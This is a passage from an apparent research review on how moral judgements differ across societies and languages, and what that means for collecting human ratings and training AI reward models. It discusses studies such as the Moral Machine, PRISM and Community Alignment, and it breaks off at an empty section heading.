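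Repeating prompts would test reliability more directly, because a rater who makes fine distinctions would give similar scores both times and a careless one probably would not. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

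## Experiments on moral judgement across societies

People who use a rating scale in the same way can still disagree about what they are rating. Psychologists study how far moral opinions differ by giving people in different societies the same short story and asking how wrong an action was, or what someone should do. The stories mostly involve theft, accidents and runaway trolleys, but raters have to make similar judgements when they compare AI assistants' answers to users who ask, for example, who was at fault in a quarrel.

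### Accidents and intentions

Many Western readers would judge someone who takes another person's bag on purpose much more harshly than someone who mistakes it for their own. Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people elsewhere agree. They asked 322 people to judge stories about theft, physical attacks, the poisoning of a well and broken food taboos. The participants came from eight traditional small-scale societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and gardeners, and two Western communities, Los Angeles and a rural part of Ukraine.

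People in all ten societies gave some weight to intentions or other mitigating circumstances, but the amount varied greatly. Participants in Los Angeles and Ukraine cared a good deal about intentions. Hugo Mercier points out in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments* that people on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, judged a series of wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were deliberate.

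One possible reason is a norm against speculating about what others are thinking. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) describes an experiment by McNamara and colleagues that compared Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The Yasawans judged accidental harm more severely than the other two groups did. But prompting people to focus on a character's thoughts affected the Yasawans most. They seem able to consider intentions but less inclined to do so unprompted, so the wording of a rating question could widen or narrow the gap between groups.

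In his reply to Mercier, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that the ten-society study had serious weaknesses in its theory and methods. The samples were also small, at about 32 people per society. The Yasawan result is more believable than most because a separate experiment supports it, but the exact ranking of the other societies is much less certain.

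A difference of this kind could change which of two AI answers people prefer. Suppose a user has accidentally killed a neighbour's goat and asks how to approach the neighbour. One answer emphasises that it was an accident, and the other says the user owes the neighbour a goat. Raters who think intentions matter a lot may prefer the first answer, while raters who care mainly about the outcome may find it evasive.

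### The Moral Machine

The largest experiment on moral choice was an online game, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). It collected 39.6 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each dilemma offered two outcomes, such as hitting three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing a child in the car. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because players chose between outcomes instead of rating them, a habit of giving high or low ratings could not affect the results.

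Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scene. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the elderly. Since one side always dies, this corresponds to sparing the young about three quarters of the time. Players also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and saving more lives.

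The researchers then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 players by the similarity of their preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

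The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. The same clusters appeared among players who used the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain them.

The clusters are easy to overinterpret. Awad and colleagues put all nine preferences on a common scale before grouping the countries, so a small disagreement about a weak preference counted as much as a large disagreement about a strong one. People in a country can have a much weaker preference for the young than average and still prefer to spare them. Cluster averages can also hide differences between individual countries. The three clusters had similar average preferences for sparing people who cross legally, but across countries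 this preference was stronger where people were richer and the rule of law was stronger.

The players chose to take part, and those from different countries probably resembled each other more than their compatriots did, since they all had internet access and an interest in driverless cars. Even so, players from countries culturally closer to the United States in the World Values Survey tended to make choices closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49), which suggests that the differences between countries were not only noise.

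### Trolley problems in more than 40 countries

The Moral Machine website also offered three versions of an older dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the loop version, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. In the footbridge version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path.

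Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the trolley problem. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in the switch version, 72% in the loop version and 51% in the footbridge version. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

The levels varied much more. Americans were far more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice one person. This contrast exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States was among the most willing Western countries and China and Japan were among the least willing Asian ones.

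Awad and colleagues connect these levels to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. People were more willing to sacrifice one person in countries with high mobility, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries. The researchers propose that people distrust anyone who would push the man, and that losing friends is worse where new ones are hard to find. The correlations were stronger within Asia, at 0.83 to 0.95, but the wide margins of error imply that only about six Asian countries had the necessary data. The researchers also acknowledge that social pressure might change what people say without changing what they believe. If so, some of the variation between countries would not reflect differences in values.

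Most experiments of this type come from industrialised countries, and the few from small-scale societies have had mixed results. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) found that Indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less willing than Canadians to sacrifice one person for the greater good. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) found high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming population in Nicaragua.

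Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested why pushing the man seems worse. They asked 27,502 people in 45 countries to rate how acceptable a sacrifice was, from 1 to 9. Some participants read a story in which the person had to use physical force against the victim, and others read one in which no such force was needed. Everyone also judged an equivalent story about a speedboat. The table shows how much physical force lowered the ratings, with the effect size (Cohen's d) in brackets.

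| Cluster | Trolley story | Speedboat story |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 points (0.38) | 1.18 points (0.59) |
| Southern | 1.10 points (0.51) | 0.72 points (0.37) |
| Western | 0.59 points (0.29) | 0.51 points (0.27) |

Physical force mattered in every cluster, and the effect sizes depend less than the points do on how people use the scale.

Bago and colleagues also tested whether physical force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. They used a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit with and without an effect, and treated values above 10 as strong evidence for the effect. The Bayes factor was far above 10 in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern cluster and 0.6 in the Eastern cluster. This does not establish that Eastern participants reason differently, because the final sample for the trolley story included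 only 323 of them, compared with 2,971 Western participants.

Those final samples were small because the planned exclusions removed 80.6% of participants. More than half of the original sample already knew about moral dilemmas of this kind, and the rules excluded 19% of the Eastern participants for confusion but 9% of the Western ones. A developer who filters raters in a similar way may keep very different fractions of each population. When the researchers kept participants who knew the dilemmas, physical force still affected judgements in every group, and the evidence for the combined effect in the Southern group became strong.

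Other work supports the idea of a shared structure. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, gave moral scenarios to 659 people in Russia, the United States, Britain and Canada. Both Russian and Western participants judged harm more severely when it came from an action rather than an omission, when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. Awad and colleagues infer that the constant order of the three trolley problems comes from basic mental processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this inference. Norms against attacking people are also extremely common and could produce the same order.

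### Analytic and holistic thought

Some psychologists trace moral differences to more general habits of thought. In *Culture and Systems of Thought* (2001), Richard Nisbett, Kaiping Peng, Incheol Choi and Ara Norenzayan argued that Westerners tend to think analytically, focusing on an object and its category, while East Asians tend to think holistically, paying more attention to context and relationships.

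In an experiment from the same year, Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American students animated underwater scenes. The Japanese students said more about the background than the Americans did. When both groups later had to recognise fish from the scenes, a new background hurt the Japanese students' performance more.

Replication results are mixed. Hannah Faye Chua, Julie Boland and Nisbett reported in 2005 that Chinese and American students also moved their eyes differently over pictures, and that the Americans looked at the main object sooner and for longer. Kris Evans, Caren Rotello, Xingshan Li and Keith Rayner ran a similar experiment in 2009 and found no cultural difference. Developers who want to use gaze as a training signal should therefore not assume that East Asian users look at a screen holistically.

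The evidence for the claim is stronger where it concerns explanations of behaviour. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022) compared residents of Seoul and Los Angeles and replicated earlier findings that East Asians mostly attribute wrongdoing to the situation, while Westerners mostly attribute it to the wrongdoer's character. If a user asks why a manager shouted at a colleague, people in Seoul may therefore prefer an answer about deadlines, while people in Los Angeles may prefer one about the manager's temper.

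But different explanations can still lead to the same verdict. Participants in both cities judged wrongs less severely, and by roughly the same amount, when they happened far away or long ago, or when an authority had approved them. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, had already studied this tendency in a more varied group of societies.

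### Judging in a second language

The language of a moral dilemma can affect a person's answer. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, randomly assigned people to read the footbridge dilemma in their first language or in one they had learned later. In the first experiment, with 317 people in four countries, 20% of those reading in their first language were willing to push the man, compared with 33% of those reading in the later one. In the second, with 725 people, the shares were 18% and 44%.

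The second experiment was designed to separate the effect of using a foreign language from the effect of a particular culture. Native Spanish speakers were more willing to push the man in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%), and native English speakers were more willing in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%). Norms associated with one of the languages could not explain both results.

Guessing more in a difficult language is unlikely to explain the rise from 18% to 44%. About four in five people would have to choose at random to produce it. The same amount of guessing would lower acceptance of the sacrifice in the switch dilemma from 81% to about 56%, but the figure in a foreign language was 80%.

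Costa and colleagues believe that a foreign language weakens people's emotional reactions. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found weaker emotions in both dilemmas, but only the choices about the footbridge changed. The weaker emotions did not account for that change. They suggest instead that people think of social and moral norms less readily in a foreign language. This explanation is more worrying for developers because, if they are right, a rater working in a second language might overlook rudeness as well as violence.

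Later research has made the effect look smaller. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 46 samples, covering 9,672 people. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. It was 0.32 for dilemmas like the footbridge, while the estimates for less personal dilemmas (0.11) and everyday moral judgements (0.12) did not differ reliably from zero. Of these, everyday judgements are the closest to what most raters do.

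Researchers also disagree about who is affected. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found a smaller effect in people who knew the foreign language better. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023) concluded that proficiency and comprehension matter for Russian speakers judging in English. But *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Russo and colleagues, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference, while the similarity of the two languages did.

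Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, found no effect of foreign language use on people's moral choices in two preregistered studies. They list several other null or reversed results and suspect that journals have favoured positive findings. Their first study had only 59 people in the foreign-language group, so it could have missed a small effect.

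That study did find that people were less sure of their choices in a foreign language. When asked to reconsider, they took an average of 16.6 seconds, compared with 9.0 in their native language, and their odds of changing their minds were about twice as high. This supports the earlier warning that a slow choice may reflect a rater's use of a second language rather than closely matched options. Repeating some items would be especially useful with raters working in a second language, since their first choices may be less settled.

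### Grammar and blame

Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky studied the effects of how different languages describe accidents. English speakers often use an agentive sentence, which names the person responsible, as in "she broke the vase". Spanish and Japanese speakers more often use a non-agentive form, closer to "the vase broke".

In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (2010), English speakers read about a restaurant fire that began when a customer's napkin caught a candle. People who read that she "toppled the candle" blamed her more than people who read that "the candle toppled", and would have made her pay roughly a third more. In *Who dunnit?* (2011), English and Spanish speakers remembered equally well who had caused deliberate events, but the Spanish speakers were worse at remembering who had caused accidents.

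The blame experiments took place in English, so they do not show that Spanish speakers blame people less. The linguist Luna Filipović argues that Spanish helps its speakers mark whether an event was accidental, which English often leaves open. The two descriptions of the candle may also differ slightly in meaning, so a reader who infers from "she toppled the candle" that the customer had more control is not necessarily mistaken. In 2016, Anita Eerland and colleagues coordinated a dozen laboratories to test a related claim, that people see more criminal intent in "was firing" than in "fired", and found no such effect.

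Even if the effect exists only within a language, translation can introduce it into comparisons between countries. "You set the price too high" and "The price is too high" give the same business advice, but only the first attributes the mistake to a person. If a translator replaces one form with the other, raters in the two countries judge different answers.

### Common ground, and disagreement among compatriots

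The anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse make the best-known case for shared morals in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
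- respecting others' property

Of the 962 judgements found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a display of dominance.

This agreement is impressive, but it concerns each kind of behaviour on its own. People who agree that helping relatives and being fair are both good can still disagree about whether a manager should hire a struggling cousin or a better-qualified stranger. An assistant's advice matters most in such conflicts, and Curry and colleagues accept that societies rank these goods differently.

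*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports that samples from the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil agreed about which reasons support which opinions. However, the participants were mostly people who take online surveys, and the questions came from American and British surveys. The reasons people favour can still differ. According to *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021), people in collectivist cultures more often appeal to social conventions, and people in individualistic cultures to abstract principles. Raters could therefore agree with an answer's verdict but disagree about the quality of its argument.

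Disagreement is often greater within countries than between them. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman combined several hundred studies in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016) and estimated that about 80% of the variation in work-related cultural values lies within countries. In the Fijian experiment, for example, two communities in one small country judged accidents differently.

A simple calculation helps to explain such figures. Suppose 60% of people in one country would push the man off the footbridge and 40% in another would. Two random people from the same country would disagree 48% of the time, and two from different countries would disagree 52% of the time. If the countries have equal populations, nationality accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers, so knowing a rater's nationality does little to predict that rater's opinion.

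Basic demographic characteristics also seem to explain little of the disagreement among Moral Machine players. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves, age, sex, education, income, politics and religion each shifted the preferences by less than 0.1, and none reversed a preference.

### When a difference changes the preferred answer

Small differences between countries can still matter, because a reward model learns from the balance of choices. In the example above, nationality explains 4% of the variation in people's answers, but the two countries have opposite majorities. Training with a weak penalty can turn a 60% majority into about 98% of replies, as in the business-plan example. An assistant trained on one country's choices would then almost always recommend pushing the man, while one trained on the other's would almost never do so.

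Whether a country's difference from the average reverses the majority judgement therefore depends on how large that majority is. Support for diverting the trolley averages 81%, so a country would have to be more than 30 points below average to reverse it. A modest difference can reverse the judgement on pushing the man, which averages 51% support. Nobody has found a country where people consider pushing the man more acceptable than pulling the switch. A reward model that learns this order from one population would probably rank the two actions correctly for others.

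The same reasoning applies to the foreign-language effect. By a standard conversion, the average effect of 0.32 for footbridge-like dilemmas would raise support for pushing the man from 18% to about 28%, still a minority. If support started at 45%, the same effect would raise it to about 59% and reverse the majority. For everyday questions, the estimated effect is small enough that it would rarely reverse a preference unless raters were almost evenly split.

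On this evidence, raters from different societies are most likely to choose different AI answers when they disagree about how far good intentions excuse harm or how to weigh one accepted duty against another. They could also choose differently when the answers offer competing explanations of the same act, if they differ in whether they blame character or circumstances. The evidence that grammar changes which answer people prefer is much weaker. None of these experiments used AI answers, which usually include caveats and often mention both sides, so raters may disagree less about them than about a dilemma with only two outcomes.

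## The same texts and AI answers judged in many countries

Since 2023, several research teams have asked people in many countries to label text as harmful or choose between a chatbot's answers, as raters for AI companies do. Their data indicate more directly how much a rater's country matters, compared with the topic and the rater's own taste.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Aida Davani and colleagues at Google asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found comments from social media. Davani, Díaz and colleagues released the ratings as a dataset in *D3CODE* (2024). At least 500 raters came from each of eight regions: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab world, the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). Each person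 rated 40 comments on a five-point scale. All the comments were in English, and every rater reported reading and writing English well.

Ratings differed significantly between regions and countries, and raters in China, Brazil and Egypt stood out. But people from the same region also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, partly because the researchers deliberately chose many comments that had divided earlier raters. In most regions, raters agreed with each other slightly more than with raters elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with everyone else.

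Even so, the choice of region can change a comment's label. On some comments, majorities in four regions found the text offensive and majorities in the other four did not.

The raters also answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Davani and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which tests whether a third factor statistically accounts for the link between two others. Care (avoiding emotional or physical harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual degradation) helped to account for the link between region and offensiveness ratings. This suggests that raters' values matter and that region is partly a rough proxy for them.

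Response style could produce part of this pattern. People rate how far they agree with the questionnaire's 36 statements, so a habit of giving high answers would raise both their moral scores and their offensiveness ratings. Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six groups by their moral scores, and the members of one group agreed strongly with statements about all six concerns. Most of them came from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab world. They may care more about all six concerns, or they may agree more readily with statements in general. Correcting for response style might help to separate these explanations, but it carries the risks described earlier.

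Davani and colleagues also conclude that comments mentioning groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion divide regions the most. They measured this by calculating the standard deviation of the eight regions' majority votes on each comment. The average was 0.47 for comments that mention such groups, 0.41 for randomly selected comments and 0.31 for comments with moral language. But if each vote counts as 0 or 1, deciding all eight votes by coin toss would give an average of 0.46. Some regions' votes came from only three people, so a comment that half the people in every region find offensive would split the regions almost at random. Comments about social groups may therefore cause disagreement within every region rather than between regions.

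Familiarity with the subject may also affect how people judge a comment. One taunting "trumpers" for defending a Christian whom the writer calls a child predator was among those that divided the regions most. Majorities in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa found it offensive, while majorities in North America and Western Europe did not. People who don't follow American politics may read it as an attack on Christians rather than on one politician.

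Raters could say that they did not understand a comment. North Americans and Western Europeans did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% for raters in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. The comments came from American internet arguments, so it seems unlikely that the raters who reported less confusion understood them better. They may have been less willing to admit confusion, or less aware of what they had missed. If so, some of their ratings reflect misunderstanding, and removing the "I do not understand" answers, as Davani and colleagues did, would not remove those ratings.

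### Chatbot conversations in the United States and India

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected judgements of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 173 raters in the United States and India for one set of 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. The raters looked for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy.

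This is far more than the usual three to five. If half the ratings of a conversation came from each country, each country's share of raters who call it unsafe would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points. That is too imprecise to judge most single conversations, but it is enough to find patterns across 990 of them.

However, Aroyo and colleagues devote their analysis to a second set of 350 conversations, which only Americans rated. DICES is therefore useful mainly as data for comparing India and the United States, and the paper shouldn't be cited as evidence that the two countries differ.

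### PRISM and the ranking of models

People who agree on what is offensive may still want different answers from an assistant. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* with 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries. Volunteers around the world had already ranked answers for OpenAssistant, but PRISM was the first large dataset to link each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

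Participants wrote their own opening prompts, two on any subject, two related to their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good, so the ratings should reflect personal opinion more closely than those used for InstructGPT.

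Participants' backgrounds had some influence on their choice of topic. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Overall, 11% of the tested links between topics and personal characteristics were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The type of conversation mattered more consistently, since it was related to the frequency of nearly every topic.

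Both region and topic affected which models people preferred. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

These shifts are hard to interpret because a model can move several places when the scores are close. Kirk and colleagues also drew random groups of 100 participants and found that the results for the leading models were quite unstable from one group to another. They report changes in rank, which do not show how much of the variation in ratings is due to country.

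Individual taste remained important. Among American participants, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being the favourite in a set of up to four. People who wrote nearly identical prompts also differed in which answers they liked. One such cluster consisted of seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists.

### Everyday answers in five countries

Participants in PRISM saw different prompts and answers, which makes it hard to separate their preferences from what they happened to ask. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by showing people in different countries the same material. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each person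 saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with public speaking, and chose one of four answers to each.

Three of the answers differed in the values they expressed, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For 70% of the prompts, the values came from one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

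- Traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual autonomy.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise diversity, personal freedom and a say in decisions.

Inglehart and Welzel chose these dimensions because they explain many of the differences between countries. But in the chatbot survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the dimensions did not explain differences between countries at all. People within each country varied widely, and the five countries' distributions looked much alike. The researchers suspect this is because they asked about ordinary tasks. The original survey asked about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride, and people who disagree about those may still want similar advice on, for example, stage fright.

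The variation within countries is probably smaller than it looks. Each person saw about seven prompts for each dimension, and the main analysis left out every case where someone chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, so a typical American's score on a dimension is based on fewer than three choices. With so few choices, even people with identical tastes would get quite different scores. These chance differences largely average out across 3,000 people, so the similarity between countries is a more reliable finding.

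The largest difference between the countries is in the omitted choices. Participants favoured the default answer in 61% of cases in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Choosing at random among the four answers would give 25%. Careless clicking can't easily explain the gap between the United States and India, because about 72% of Indian participants' choices would have to be random to lower the rate from 61% to 35%. Poor translation can't fully explain it either, because the same translators worked on all four answers and half of the Indian participants read them in English.

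The default answer seems to have suited Americans better than Indians for some reason that the two value dimensions miss, such as its tone or level of detail. The survey was not designed to identify the reason. A developer who looked only at the value scores would conclude that country hardly matters, although the popularity of the default answer suggests that it matters a good deal.

### When the preferred answer is missing

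A rater can only choose from the answers on the screen. Suppose someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others secular advice. If all the answers are secular, a religious rater has to choose among them on other grounds, such as length or warmth.

The formula for training a reward model explains why this matters. Let c be the amount of religious comfort in an answer and d the amount of practical advice, and suppose that the reward is a × c + b × d. The model learns only from the difference between two answers:

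r(y₁) − r(y₂) = a(c₁ − c₂) + b(d₁ − d₂)

If neither answer contains any religious comfort, then c₁ − c₂ is zero and a disappears, so the data fit equally well whether people love religious comfort or hate it. Hiring more religious raters would not help, because their choices would contain no information about a either. This is the extreme case of the earlier result, where changing how often options appeared altered their ranking, because here an option never appears.

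Zhang and colleagues gave their everyday prompts to 21 leading open and commercial models, and GPT-4o judged which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Developers usually get several candidate answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words, which is called sampling. On average, four sampled answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Adding randomness did not reliably raise these rates, since a model can word the same advice in many ways.

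They summarise the mismatch by saying that the models' answers match only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people whose value scores fall in the same range as the models' scores, and the scores exclude every choice of the default answer. Since Americans chose that answer 61% of the time, many people outside the range were evidently quite happy with a standard model's answer.

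As a remedy, the researchers ask one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

They then used the prompts from PRISM to test whether this affects what a model can learn. GPT-4o replaced the human raters and picked the answer that best fitted a chosen value. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B model, partly with direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the model expressed the chosen value more strongly after training than before. A result of 50% means no change.

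| Chosen value | Sampled from one model | Sampled from 21 models (PRISM's own answers) | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

This is good evidence that the candidate answers limit what training can achieve. The simulated rater had the same aim throughout, so the differences between columns come from the answers. Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from ordinary samples, because several results are well above 50%. But one model instructed to give varied answers did better than 21 models without that instruction, so collecting answers from many companies is a poor substitute for asking for variety.

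Language may be another source of variety. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. Raters would not see this variation if a developer wrote the candidate answers in English and then translated them.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Raters chose among four answers, first to prepared prompts and then to prompts of their own. They were told to follow their personal opinion and ignore what the company might value.

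At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so it is possible to see where they disagreed. But the researchers excluded politics, health, hate speech and human rights when they generated the prepared prompts. Countries seem most likely to disagree on topics like these, so similar choices on the shared prompts would be little evidence of agreement on them. Raters could bring up such topics themselves, but then few others would have judged the same prompt.

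All the candidate answers came from Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting it for diverse values yields one model's range of answers, which may not include the one a particular community wants. In a small earlier study, Zhang and colleagues let people in each country describe or write an answer when none of the options suited them. This is slower than choosing, but it is the only method in this section that could reveal an answer no model had produced.

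### HelpSteer3's rater pool

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset has the widest geographical range. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers from 17 models, though their presentation slides put the number of countries and regions at more than 80. About a fifth of the roughly 40,000 comparisons are in 13 languages other than English, including Chinese, Korean, French and Spanish.

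The number of countries is misleading about who judged what. In the general English part, the largest of four, 88% of the raters were in just four countries: the United States (57.3%), Britain (16.9%), Canada (10.8%) and Australia (3.3%). India supplied 2.8%. India and Egypt were much better represented among the raters of computer code, where cultural norms probably matter less. Raters in China and South Korea worked mainly on prompts in languages other than English, so the data contain few cases of Koreans and Americans judging the same answers.

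Raters of the general part often said that one answer was clearly better, while raters of the multilingual part gave more scores near the middle. This difference may not be cultural, even though it resembles patterns described in the research on midpoint responding. Wang and colleagues point out that different companies managed the two groups and may have trained them differently, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

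Processing the scores also removes disagreement. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores that were closest together and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2 points. If five raters give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, the method keeps the first three and records a preference of 2, so the result doesn't show that two of the five preferred the first answer. This makes sense for a factual question, where the two may have missed an error, but for a question of manners it could remove a minority's norm from the data.

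Detailed guidelines further reduced the room for local opinion. They told raters they could reasonably assume that users are fluent in English. An English answer to a Chinese question therefore lost 2 points for clarity and a Japanese answer lost 4, although many people in China might consider both equally useless.

### Language, nationality and the number of raters

| Dataset | Raters | Language of the material | Ratings per item |
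|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 4,309 in 21 countries | English | At least 3 per region |
| DICES, 990 conversations | 173 in 2 countries | English | 60–70 |
| PRISM | 1,500 born in 75 countries | 99% English | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 15,000 in 5 countries | 5 languages | About 1,000 per country |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in 5 countries | 5 languages | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
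| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 in 77 countries and regions | English and 13 others | 3 after filtering |

All these people took part online, and most had to know English. Even Italians who judged Italian answers for Community Alignment needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checked their written explanations in English. Half of the French raters had at least some graduate education. As with Moral Machine players, such samples may understate the differences between countries, while reading in a second language may add differences unrelated to values. It is unclear which effect is larger.

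Nationality is also a crude proxy for culture. Davani and colleagues did not analyse differences specific to one region, such as caste, and an average for India combines people who share neither a language nor a religion. If two communities in one country have opposite norms, their average rating can match that of a country where most people have no strong view. Culture could therefore have a large effect on ratings even if the measured effect of country is small.

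It takes many ratings to tell whether two countries judge a particular answer differently. If n people in each country rate it and opinion is fairly evenly divided, the difference between the countries has a margin of error of roughly 139/√n percentage points. That is 80 points with three people in each country, 44 with ten and 4 with 1,000. Only the YouGov survey can reliably detect a modest difference on a single prompt. The other datasets are better suited to averages over many items, but averaging can hide differences that go in opposite directions.

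The YouGov survey achieved this precision by using prompts written in English and translated. The researchers dropped a few that made little sense in other countries, such as a question about the SAT, an American university entrance test. This keeps the comparison fair but favours topics that are familiar in many countries. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, which are more likely to include what matters locally, but hardly any two people judged the same answers. A study could combine the two approaches by collecting prompts in each country's own language, translating them into all the other languages and giving each one to several hundred people per country.

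## Tests of whose judgements reward models reproduce

To check whether a reward model favours one population's judgements, researchers take pairs of answers for which they know each group's preference, score both answers with the model, and count how often the answer each group preferred gets the higher score. These counts show whether the model agrees less with one group, but finding out why is harder.

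### Lower accuracy and imposed norms

A reward model may be worse at scoring text in some languages, or it may process the text well but score it by another population's standards. Suppose people in countries A and B compare the same 100 pairs of answers, all in B's language. In 80 pairs, one answer contains a plain mistake, and people in both countries reject that answer. In the other 20, people in A prefer the direct answer and people in B prefer the deferential one. The table gives invented results for two reward models.

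| Reward model | Correct on the 80 shared pairs | Sides with B on the other 20 | Agreement with B | Agreement with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads B's language poorly | 60 | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| Applies A's norms | 68 | 2 | 70% | 86% |

Both models agree with B's judgements 70% of the time, so an auditor who had only those judgements could not tell the models apart. More training text in B's language should help the first model, but the second needs training on choices made by people in B.

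A test can therefore reveal imposed norms only if it includes pairs on which populations disagree, and ideally it should include both populations' judgements of those pairs. Most published tests do not meet this standard.

### Agreement with different groups

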